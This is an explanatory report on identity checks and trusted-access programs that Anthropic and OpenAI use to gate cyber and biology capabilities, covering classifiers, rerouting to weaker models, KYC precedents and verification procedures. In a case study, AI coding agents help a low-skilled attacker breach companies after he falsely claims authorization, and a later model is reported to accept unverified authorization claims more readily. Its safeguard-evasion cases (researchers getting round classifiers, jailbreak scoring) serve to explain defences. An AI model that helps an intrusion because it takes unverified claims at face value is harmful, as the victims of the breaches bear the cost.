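# Identity verification and trusted-access programs for sensitive AI capabilities

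## What identity checks on AI models are and where they came from

Some AI companies require customers to prove who they are before using certain abilities of their models. This requirement, called an identity gate, is usually part of a trusted-access program, in which vetted users get fewer refusals than the public or get a model the public cannot use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such programs for computer security, and Anthropic runs another for the life sciences.

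The typical applicant for verified access does honest work that looks like an attack. For example, a tester who has found a bug in an employer's software may want to know whether an intruder could exploit it. Programmers with long lists of bugs tend to fix the provably dangerous ones first, so the tester asks Claude for a working demonstration, and Claude's safeguards block the request. In its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, Anthropic lists exploit validation as an example of work that its safeguards may block and invites people who do such work to apply for verified access. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and accept extra terms. If Anthropic approves an application, it relaxes the safeguards for that kind of work. It aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within two days.

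*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a request that was blocked in April 2026. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. Helton received an error message about a breach of the usage policy, with a link to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form for people whose work had been blocked but who believed it was legitimate. Anthropic approved Helton a few days later. SC Media, drawing on The Register, reported more than 30 complaints that month about Claude Code finding policy violations in seemingly harmless content. Helton's case was therefore not isolated, though the number of complaints doesn't give an error rate, because it includes only people annoyed enough to complain.

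### Hosted models and open-weight models

An identity check works only if the developer controls access to the model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that runs on computers. With a hosted model, the file stays on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer knows which account sent a request and can scan it, decline to answer it or close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see requests or refuse them.

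*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points to two further consequences. A developer who hosts a model can withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall a published file, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. Users can also alter an open-weight model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the user chooses, can remove the refusals that the developer put in. Researchers have tried to build locks into the file itself, such as weights that work properly only with a secret key, or a model that stops performing if anyone changes it. Shevlane surveyed these attempts and still judged software on someone else's computer hard to control.

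### Why the wording of a request is not enough

Hosted models decline requests in two main ways. Developers train the model itself to refuse. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of something OpenAI's model has learned to turn down. Developers also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and then block, flag or reroute those in restricted categories. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers a biology classifier, Opus 5, which has less biological ability, answers instead.

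Because safeguards are partly outside the model, a company can sell one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable was open to everyone and had the stricter safeguards, while Mythos was available only through trusted access.

Many requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve defense or research but also attacks. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to patch the code or an attacker who has copied it. The problem is harder in biology because researchers must sometimes produce a dangerous agent to develop a treatment. Anthropic mentions live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom.

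In July 2026 Anthropic set out how its classifiers for Fable 5 sorted security requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, where attackers gain far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or breaking into a system to test it.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems.
- Benign use, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw.

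The second category matters most for identity gates. Professionals do these things every day precisely because criminals do them. According to Anthropic, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier given only text can't establish either, since anyone can type "I am authorized." Anthropic therefore planned to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be acting properly.

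Safeguards that judge a request by its text alone also block legitimate users. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests, a band the company calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wider margin produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks or reroutes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more carefully written rules, and in its own tests the number of biology requests that fell back to the weaker model dropped by about 85%.

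That improvement did not require identity checks. Better classifiers can let through a patient's question about a lab result, because it is harmless whoever asks it. They help virologists much less. After the August update, Fable 5 still routed professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic pointed to trusted access as the way to unlock Fable 5 for that work. Identity checks address these remaining cases, where the right answer to the same request depends on who is asking.

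### Payment, identity, purpose and monitoring

These programs distinguish between four things that are easily confused: paying for an account, verifying an identity, vetting a purpose and monitoring use, so a customer who passes one can still fail the next.

Payment alone does not secure access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's security offerings. Applicants to Anthropic's security program need a paid account or a linked cloud account, but having one only lets them apply. Under OpenAI's rules in force in late 2026, a purchase or contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak, its suite of security products.

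Identity verification ties an account to a real person, and business verification ties it to a legal entity, but neither shows what the user intends to do. For individuals, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID (no scans or driver's licenses on a phone) and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations also provide a legal name, an address and a business registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic says it uses the data to confirm who someone is and to meet legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* reported that OpenAI had announced its own check for organizations that want its latest models.

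Vetting an applicant's purpose requires judgment, and a company can reject someone at this step even if their identity documents are valid. OpenAI considers identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. An early October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organization might not be admitted, including the nature of its work and the customers it ultimately serves. Applicants can't always tell which step they failed. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that OpenAI's program rejected their application even though the Persona check had succeeded. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. The researcher suspected a bug and may have been right, but the rejection message gave a failed identity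 check and an ineligible account as alternative reasons without specifying which applied.

Monitoring starts after approval and covers what the customer does with the model rather than who the customer is. Anthropic requires members of its security program to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, unless they already hold an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. The April form was stricter and excluded organizations whose contracts barred Anthropic from keeping their data. Under OpenAI's rules, some safeguards still apply to even the most trusted customers after approval, and an approved organization must turn on reduced refusals before they take effect.

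OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that asking for identification and a professional use case will not prevent all misuse.

### From banks to cloud computing to models

Banks were checking customers' identities before AI companies were. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify who a customer is and assess the risk they pose, before and during service. In the United States, the duty to run these checks comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), banks must identify customers and the people who really own a corporate customer, assess the risk, look harder at risky cases, keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, has promoted common standards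 across countries since 1989.

The banking rules have a mixed record. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 prompted them to. When the law made banks report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance with rules against financial crime cost institutions $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities, small firms and poor customers because checking them cost more than they brought in.

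Helton compares the AI programs directly with banking, matching Anthropic's verification to a bank's identity check, its blocks to the bank's search for abnormal activity, and its special treatment of offensive security work to the extra scrutiny of risky customers. The first and third comparisons hold up well. The second is looser, because a bank compares customers with their own expected behavior, while Anthropic's classifiers, as the company describes them, mostly assess the content of requests. A larger difference is that banks are legally required to check customers, and they report to the state. Anthropic's program runs on the company's own terms, which let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

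The idea of controlled access to models has a separate origin. Around 2020, AI researchers mostly debated which models and code to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane argued that they should not be limited to that choice. Researchers at Microsoft had released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online had a working chatbot and the rest did not, so withholding information could not separate good uses from bad.

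Shevlane's alternative, structured access, was to let people use the model without giving them the model file. It needs use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what. It also needs modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was the early example. OpenAI approved and monitored users, allowed some uses (extracting keywords from a passage), forbade others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. Shevlane also suggested giving different kinds of user different levels of access, much as the programs of 2026 do.

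The obvious objection to this approach was that it concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane accepted that they might judge badly or follow their commercial interests, and proposed that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane also replied that open release lets each user use a model freely but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a fair point about open release, but it doesn't help someone a company has wrongly refused unless somebody outside the company can hear the complaint.

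Egan and Heim brought KYC into AI policy in 2023, at a different point in the supply chain. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from American cloud providers, which had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim proposed that the government require identity checks on any customer whose total computation passed a threshold, set at first around the amount used to train leading models such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could measure this without looking at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim expected customers to try structuring here too, by splitting a large training run into pieces, and wanted providers to share information to catch it.

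Their proposal covered the few organizations able to train a frontier model, but not the people who use a finished one. The proposal acknowledged that some smaller models with worrying uses in chemistry or hacking would fall below the threshold. The later programs check those users and their intended uses. An earlier safeguards plan from Anthropic already allowed some users to access models without the usual classifier restrictions. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) had stated the general principle that defenders should get broad access to advanced security capabilities, and that this access should scale with trust, validation and safeguards.

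### Two open questions

OpenAI announced its security program as a pilot in February 2026, and companies often drop pilots. One question is therefore whether identity checks lasted and expanded after 2025, and whom they let in and kept out during that time.

The other question is what a gate protects when open-weight models follow closely behind the hosted ones. In the same February announcement, OpenAI said it expected many models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he warned, ransomware gangs could find and weaponize bugs cheaply and without leaving traces for the police. The warning suggests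 two possible benefits of a gate, and either could hold without the other. A gate may give defenders time to fix bugs before attackers have the same tools. It may also keep some attackers on services where somebody can see them, for as long as the hosted model remains worth the risk of using.

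## Choosing which capabilities to put behind a check

A company that verifies identities has to decide which requests need a verified user. Checking too few lets attackers get dangerous help anonymously, while checking too many forces programmers to prove their identity just to fix their own code. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer some security help to everyone, limit some to verified users, and refuse some entirely.

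### Open, verified and closed

Anthropic's July 2026 rules for Claude Fable 5 classed debugging, reading security logs, responding to a break-in, and taking malware apart to see how it works as benign work open to everyone. The rules put penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development in the high-risk category, which Anthropic planned to block. By October 6, Anthropic offered both to vetted organizations, with permissions that depend on a member's tier. It still bars every member from mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose.

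A company that can check who is asking has less reason to refuse everyone help that honest people sometimes need. In July, Anthropic conceded that defenders regularly use two techniques on its prohibited list, evading security software and copying data out of a network, but it prohibited them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. The October list of barred activities names neither, and approved red teams, who imitate attackers to test an organization's defenses, may now develop offensive tools. However, the October list gives only examples, so leaving out a technique doesn't mean it is allowed.

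The boundary between open and verified work is also blurry. Malware analysis was classed as benign in July, but in October it was listed among the uses for the lowest verified tier. The likely reason is in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's general models block most security work while it tries to reduce false positives. Part of the benefit of verification is therefore access to work that is meant to be open but that the classifier blocks by mistake.

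OpenAI, whose models refuse to help steal credentials, has a similar program. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology company WWT, recommends joining both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs. It lists work for which the two companies relax refusals: judging whether a flaw is exploitable, reverse-engineering malware and compiled programs, building ways to detect attacks, and checking that patches work.

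Anthropic considers what people can already do without the model, as well as whether a skill helps attackers more than defenders. For Fable 5, it aimed to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If many models can already find a flaw, Anthropic would rather Fable help someone find and fix it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. One example in the draft is a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. That would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

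### How the line moves

If the line between open and restricted capabilities depends on what other tools can do, it has to move as those tools improve. Better safeguards and government pressure also moved it in 2026.

In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for securing critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the purpose was to allow time to fix flaws before similar models reached everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were enough, and that it released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later.

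A developer can limit a model to certain users only as precisely as it can check who they are. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, three days after their June 9 release. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

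Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. This was routine defensive work by the company's reasoning about uplift. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, accepting that it would flag more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

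Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on September 1, announcing in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that anyone could use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. It kept blocking exploit development and the search for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship. It reasoned that people who defend a program usually have the source, while attackers often have only the binary. Having the source is a rough proxy for being a defender. Attackers can also get open-source code, and a company may have good reasons to inspect a binary it has bought, as Anthropic admits.

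The test results in the same document support treating bug-finding and exploit-writing differently. On an internal test built from open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model (79.4%). The models differed more in exploiting the flaws. Mythos 5.1 reached the top score, full control of the program's execution, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. In a test on known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's usual defenses removed, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. Opening up exploit-writing would therefore have helped attackers much more than opening up bug-finding, which gave them little they couldn't get from Opus 5.

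The public safeguards loosened again in November, when Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Separate models, lighter safeguards and rerouting

A developer can put a restricted capability in a separate model. OpenAI, for example, offers its security models under their own names. Lawfare described tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for qualifying defenders, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber soon afterwards.

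Separate models are appealing because a public model can't leak what it never learned. Wybitul (2025) makes this point in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* but considers the method impractical, because a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. The security advantage is also lost if the public model has the knowledge and has only learned to refuse, since a user who gets past the refusals can then obtain it.

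Anthropic instead sells one model as both Fable and Mythos, which avoids training a second model and gives vetted users the model's full ability. The disadvantage is that the public version has every capability the company wants to restrict, and only safeguards prevent people from using them. On Fable 5.1, the safeguards work in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, checks the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything related to security. A language model used as a classifier then examines the flagged conversations, and blocking depends on the two results combined. Anthropic judged these safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get around.

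Rerouting determines what an unverified user gets after a block. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send flagged security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while customers building their own software on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. A patient or programmer who triggers the classifier by accident still gets some help, as does an attacker, but only as much as the weaker model will give. Because the classifiers were triggered throughout Anthropic's security tests, the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only for requests the classifiers catch, and test questions about writing exploits are easier to recognize than disguised attacks.

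Rerouting also makes the public model worse at unrelated work. According to a footnote in Anthropic's results, cited in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the security safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security. The post also notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. If so, the fallback can be the weak point, and developers should test its defenses as carefully as the main model's.

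Users need to know when a system switches their request to another model, because otherwise they may trust a worse answer when they could have applied for verification or complained. When Fable 5 returned in July, paddo writes, people thought it had become dumber, until outside testers showed that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also planned a hidden limit on requests for help in developing frontier language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company reversed this and made those requests fall back to Opus 4.8 visibly, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

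### An attacker who claimed authorization

The main argument for checking users is that an attacker and a professional can type the same words. In June 2026, OALABS, a security research group, published unusually complete evidence for this in its analysis of a real attack. The attacker had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's files and passed them to OALABS, which recovered the full logs.

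Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) summarizes the logs of an attacker who broke into at least 14 companies over more than 1,000 sessions. He often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest, and he generally claimed that the work was authorized testing or research. Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex one. Most came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which is hard to pass off as a security test. The logs contain no evidence that he made money from it.

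The detection rate can't be calculated from ten flags in 1,000 sessions, because the attacker also used Claude for innocent tasks, such as editing his resume, and the number of sessions that should have raised a flag is unknown. The models involved, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, also predate the stricter classifiers of summer 2026, which would probably have blocked more of this work but also more honest testing. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew the narrower conclusion that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate work without more context, which seems right. The safeguards did detect the attacker when the text revealed what he was doing, but only after he had obtained the data.

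*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes an earlier incident in which, according to Anthropic, hackers posed as authorized testers when using Claude Code, but it criticizes the company for publishing too little technical evidence for others to use. Newer models are not clearly harder to deceive this way. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

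The OALABS case also shows a limit of identity checks. The attacker used a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer, and the attacker's files contained other stolen copies. A check on the developer would have confirmed a real person with an ordinary job. Verification would have helped only if the developer's access had been hard to steal.

### What a check does to the numbers

Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits, and 100 of them are malicious. A check that passes 80% of the legitimate users and 5% of the malicious ones would admit 7,920 legitimate users and 5 malicious ones. The malicious share would fall from 1% to about 0.06%, but the check would also shut out 1,980 legitimate users. If 30% of the malicious users passed instead, the malicious share would be about 0.38%.

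| Invented example | No check | Check passes 5% of malicious users | Check passes 30% of malicious users | Help blocked for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users admitted | 9,900 | 7,920 | 7,920 | 0 |
| Malicious users admitted | 100 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Malicious share of those admitted | 1% | 0.06% | 0.38% | none admitted |
| Legitimate users refused per malicious user refused | none refused | 21 | 28 | 99 |

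The share of admitted users who are malicious depends on the ratio between the pass rates for malicious and legitimate applicants. If 5% of malicious applicants and 80% of legitimate ones pass, the odds that an admitted user is malicious are one-sixteenth of the odds for an applicant. If 30% of malicious applicants pass, the odds fall only to three-eighths. A stricter check reduces the share only if it lowers the pass rate proportionally more for malicious applicants than for legitimate ones. If a longer form halves both rates, the share stays the same and thousands more legitimate applicants lose access.

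The check's value depends on the alternative. Compared with open access, it stops 95 attackers but denies help to 1,980 honest users. If the alternative is a total block, the check lets 7,920 honest users get help but also admits 5 attackers. These counts weight all attackers equally, though some are more dangerous than others. Those who pass may be better organized than those who fail, in which case harm would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of attackers.

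### The case for access controls

Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Either a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect might ask it. Wybitul thinks that safety systems handle such questions badly, both refusing legitimate users and answering attackers who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking parts.

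Wybitul proposes that experts divide a field into categories by risk. In the paper's sketch for biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier reads the model's output as it is generated, identifies the category and checks whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse or, in borderline cases, answer and keep more detailed records. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a basic identity check at under $2 per user.

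The argument for verification is strongest for requests that developers already refuse. If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users gain a way to get access and lose nothing. Safety need not suffer either, provided the check deters nearly all adversaries. But a company can also use the same system to restrict requests that used to be open, which burdens honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries, but the burden would fall mostly on people who study pathogens for a living.

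A more serious objection is that credentials don't reveal intent, and Wybitul's own account of the problem depends partly on intent. A certified virologist can have bad intentions, and a thief can use a certified virologist's account. The claim that safety need not suffer therefore depends on what share of malicious users pass the checks. Wybitul assumes this share can be made low but doesn't measure it. He also says basic identity checks would mainly deter people and leave a trail for investigators, which is a more modest and more believable benefit than solving the dilemma, as the title claims to do.

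The classifier also remains a weak point, because the system requires a credential only when the classifier recognizes a question as sensitive. Wybitul suggests storing knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate module of the model, so that anyone who kept the module from switching on to avoid detection would also lose access to that knowledge. Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has tested this design.

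### The case for giving defenders a head start

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a strategy of "differential access", in which developers should shape who gets AI security tools so that defenders benefit more than attackers. According to IAPS's summary, developers should actively promote lower-risk tools, especially to strategically important defenders, and distribute medium-risk tools in a controlled way, giving certain defenders access first. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes limits on access to capabilities that could threaten national security.

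These levels resemble the companies' sorting of requests, but under the report's approach, a developer must also get people such as power grid operators to use the tools it leaves open. Success is also measured differently, so in the invented example, five malicious users among 7,925 might be acceptable if the others fix flaws faster than those five can exploit them.

The strongest objection is that access to a model doesn't fix flaws by itself. A small water utility with no security staff can receive a list of 500 flaws and be no safer, because somebody still has to write, test and install the patches. The team behind the report made a similar complaint in Lawfare in 2026, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity where organizations need it most. The R Street Institute went further, arguing that finding and patching bugs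 is more effective than tiering access. This is a false choice, since Glasswing restricted access to give defenders time to find and patch bugs. But the institute is right that this time helps only to the extent that defenders use it to patch.

Anthropic has since announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which should help pay for the repairs. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, still considered the companies' programs important but too limited in scope, and wanted the US government to lead their expansion.

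## Verifying a person or an organization

A company has to find out who an applicant is before it can decide whether to trust them with restricted work. OpenAI and Anthropic both use identity verification for people and business verification for organizations. OpenAI started a year before Anthropic, and at first it asked for ID from customers who simply wanted to use its newest models.

### OpenAI's organization verification

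OpenAI launched its check in April 2025 for customers of its API, the interface through which programmers build software on its models. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) describes the original rules. Someone from the organization had to present a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI warned that some organizations would not qualify. Organizations that didn't verify kept access to the models they already had, and OpenAI said the restricted models might eventually become available to everyone.

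OpenAI verified an organization by checking the identity of a person. ax Inc.'s *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a guide for developers, describes the steps. The applicant went from OpenAI's settings to the website of Persona, the outside verification company, and consented to the processing of biometric information. The applicant then chose a country and document type, photographed the document and completed a facial recognition step. After that, OpenAI's platform displayed the organization as verified. Singh's list of requirements includes no company documents.

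Users found out by trial what OpenAI was withholding from unverified customers. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, unverified customers in the three lowest usage tiers could not use the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini through the API. Those in the top two tiers could use the models but didn't receive summaries of their reasoning. The image model gpt-image-1 soon required verification too. Later in 2025, unverified organizations could use GPT-5 but could not stream it, so they received each answer all at once instead of piece by piece. In the thread *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, the original poster thought a model should be either fully open or fully restricted. OpenAI may have restricted only streaming because a company can screen a finished answer before sending it, whereas part of a streamed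 answer has already reached the user by the time it is finished.

The current rules separate the two checks. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, updated around October 20, 2026, an organization seeking business verification must provide its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and contact details, and information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI can also ask for a tax or registration number, business documents, and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the organization. It may check this information against registration or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening", which it doesn't define.

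OpenAI's identity verification requires an original, physical government ID with a name, date of birth and clear portrait, plus a selfie if requested. Passports, driver's licenses, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards qualify, but scans, screenshots and digital licenses do not. A stricter rule has replaced the 90-day limit. Each person can now verify only one account or organization, and further attempts may lead to blocked access.

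OpenAI requires verification for certain products, features, models and programs. It doesn't name the models in its rules, and it tells customers to follow the prompt they receive. Advertisers need only the business check. OpenAI's *Image generation*, which covers the two versions of GPT Image 2.5, says developers may have to verify before using the GPT Image models. Applicants to Daybreak, the security program, may also have to verify, though large customers may have their organization reviewed instead of completing an individual ID check. Passing verification for one product doesn't necessarily give access to another.

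### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. A spokesperson said this applied to a small number of cases in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. On its help page, Anthropic gave broader grounds, saying a user might see a prompt when using certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified the capabilities.

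By October, everyone applying to Anthropic's security program had to verify their identity. The same kind of check now applied both to people whose behavior looked suspicious and to professionals seeking trusted access.

Applicants to the program verify as either an individual or a business. A business submits its registration details, and the person applying must also show ID and be an owner or administrator of the organization's account. Anthropic tells organizations to use an email address at their own domain if they have one. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and organizations applying for the higher tiers must provide extra evidence about their security work.

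| | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | API customers who want the newest models or certain features | Customers whom a product, feature, model or program requires to verify | Applicants to the security program and other users who receive a prompt |
| Evidence about the person | Government ID and face check | Physical government ID, and a selfie if requested | Physical government ID, and a live selfie if requested |
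| Evidence about the organization | None listed | Legal name, address, activities, and official number or documents if requested | Legal name, address and registration number |
| Limit | One organization per ID every 90 days | One account or organization per person | One application per organization for the security program |

### What the checks establish

According to a description quoted by users in the 2025 forum thread, a selfie check typically begins by comparing the information on the ID with official databases and anything else the user supplied. The system then compares the selfie with the portrait on the document and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. If every step works, the company knows that the document is probably genuine and that its owner was present for the check.

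Verifying identity makes bans harder to escape and gives investigators a name. But a real passport doesn't prove that its holder has good intentions or will be the one using the account later. Someone can steal access from a person who would pass any ID check, as in the OALABS case. Even without a theft, an organization may have one administrator verified and then give dozens of employees access.

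Business verification establishes that a legal entity exists and, if the AI company asks for proof, that the applicant may act for it. It doesn't establish that the entity does the work it describes, since a front company or a firm founded last month can have a valid registration number. Banks must also find out who really owns a corporate customer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists ownership among the standard information it requests, although OpenAI's undefined risk screening might cover it.

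Some screening doesn't require a document. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, the pseudonymous security researcher vmfunc used public certificate records to show that Persona had run a service called openai-watchlistdb since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced its ID check. In emails that vmfunc published, Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that the service compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, used no facial data and kept nothing. vmfunc could confirm the dates but not the rest of this account.

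Song also said that across Persona's whole business, more than 99% of matches against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed people, such as senior officials, are false. Nearly everyone the screening flags is therefore an innocent person with similar details to someone listed, though this doesn't mean that it flags most customers. Twenty entries on the lists cause more than 40% of the false matches, so people who share those details are likely to be flagged repeatedly. Song said Persona doesn't recommend fully automating decisions in all cases, especially rejections, but did not explain what OpenAI does with a match.

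### Why the companies ask for ID

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was adopting verification because a small minority of developers broke its usage policies. It said verification would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to other developers. Anthropic says its checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations.

Outside observers suspected that OpenAI also wanted to protect its models from being copied. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers and gain some of that model's ability without access to the weights. Singh recalled a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had taken large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, possibly for this purpose. Forrester listed OpenAI's likely reasons as preventing intellectual property theft, shutting out malicious developers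 and those from hostile countries, enforcing each customer's usage limits, and connecting real identities to dangerous prompts that get past the safeguards.

Concern about copying could explain why OpenAI withheld summaries of a model's reasoning even from unverified customers in its top tiers, since those summaries are useful training material for a competitor. It explains the restriction on the image model less well, because fake pictures of real people are a more obvious worry there. Limiting how many organizations one ID can verify helps prevent both copying and misuse, because users then have more difficulty returning after a ban or spreading a large volume of requests across many accounts.

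It is hard to exclude countries with these checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that OpenAI introduced verification after announcing that it would remove the accounts of certain users from China and North Korea. But Singh reported that OpenAI accepted IDs from more than 200 countries, and a document shows who issued it, not where its holder is. Both companies also accept driver's licenses, which people can often get in countries where they aren't citizens. The standard check would therefore not have satisfied the US export order of June 2026, which required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models.

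### How honest applicants fail

Most of the verification failures that the companies describe have mundane causes. Anthropic mentions blurry photos, expired IDs, wrong registration numbers and technical faults. OpenAI's list is similar but also includes organizations that do not meet its current eligibility requirements, so an applicant rejected by OpenAI may have submitted a bad photo or may be ineligible.

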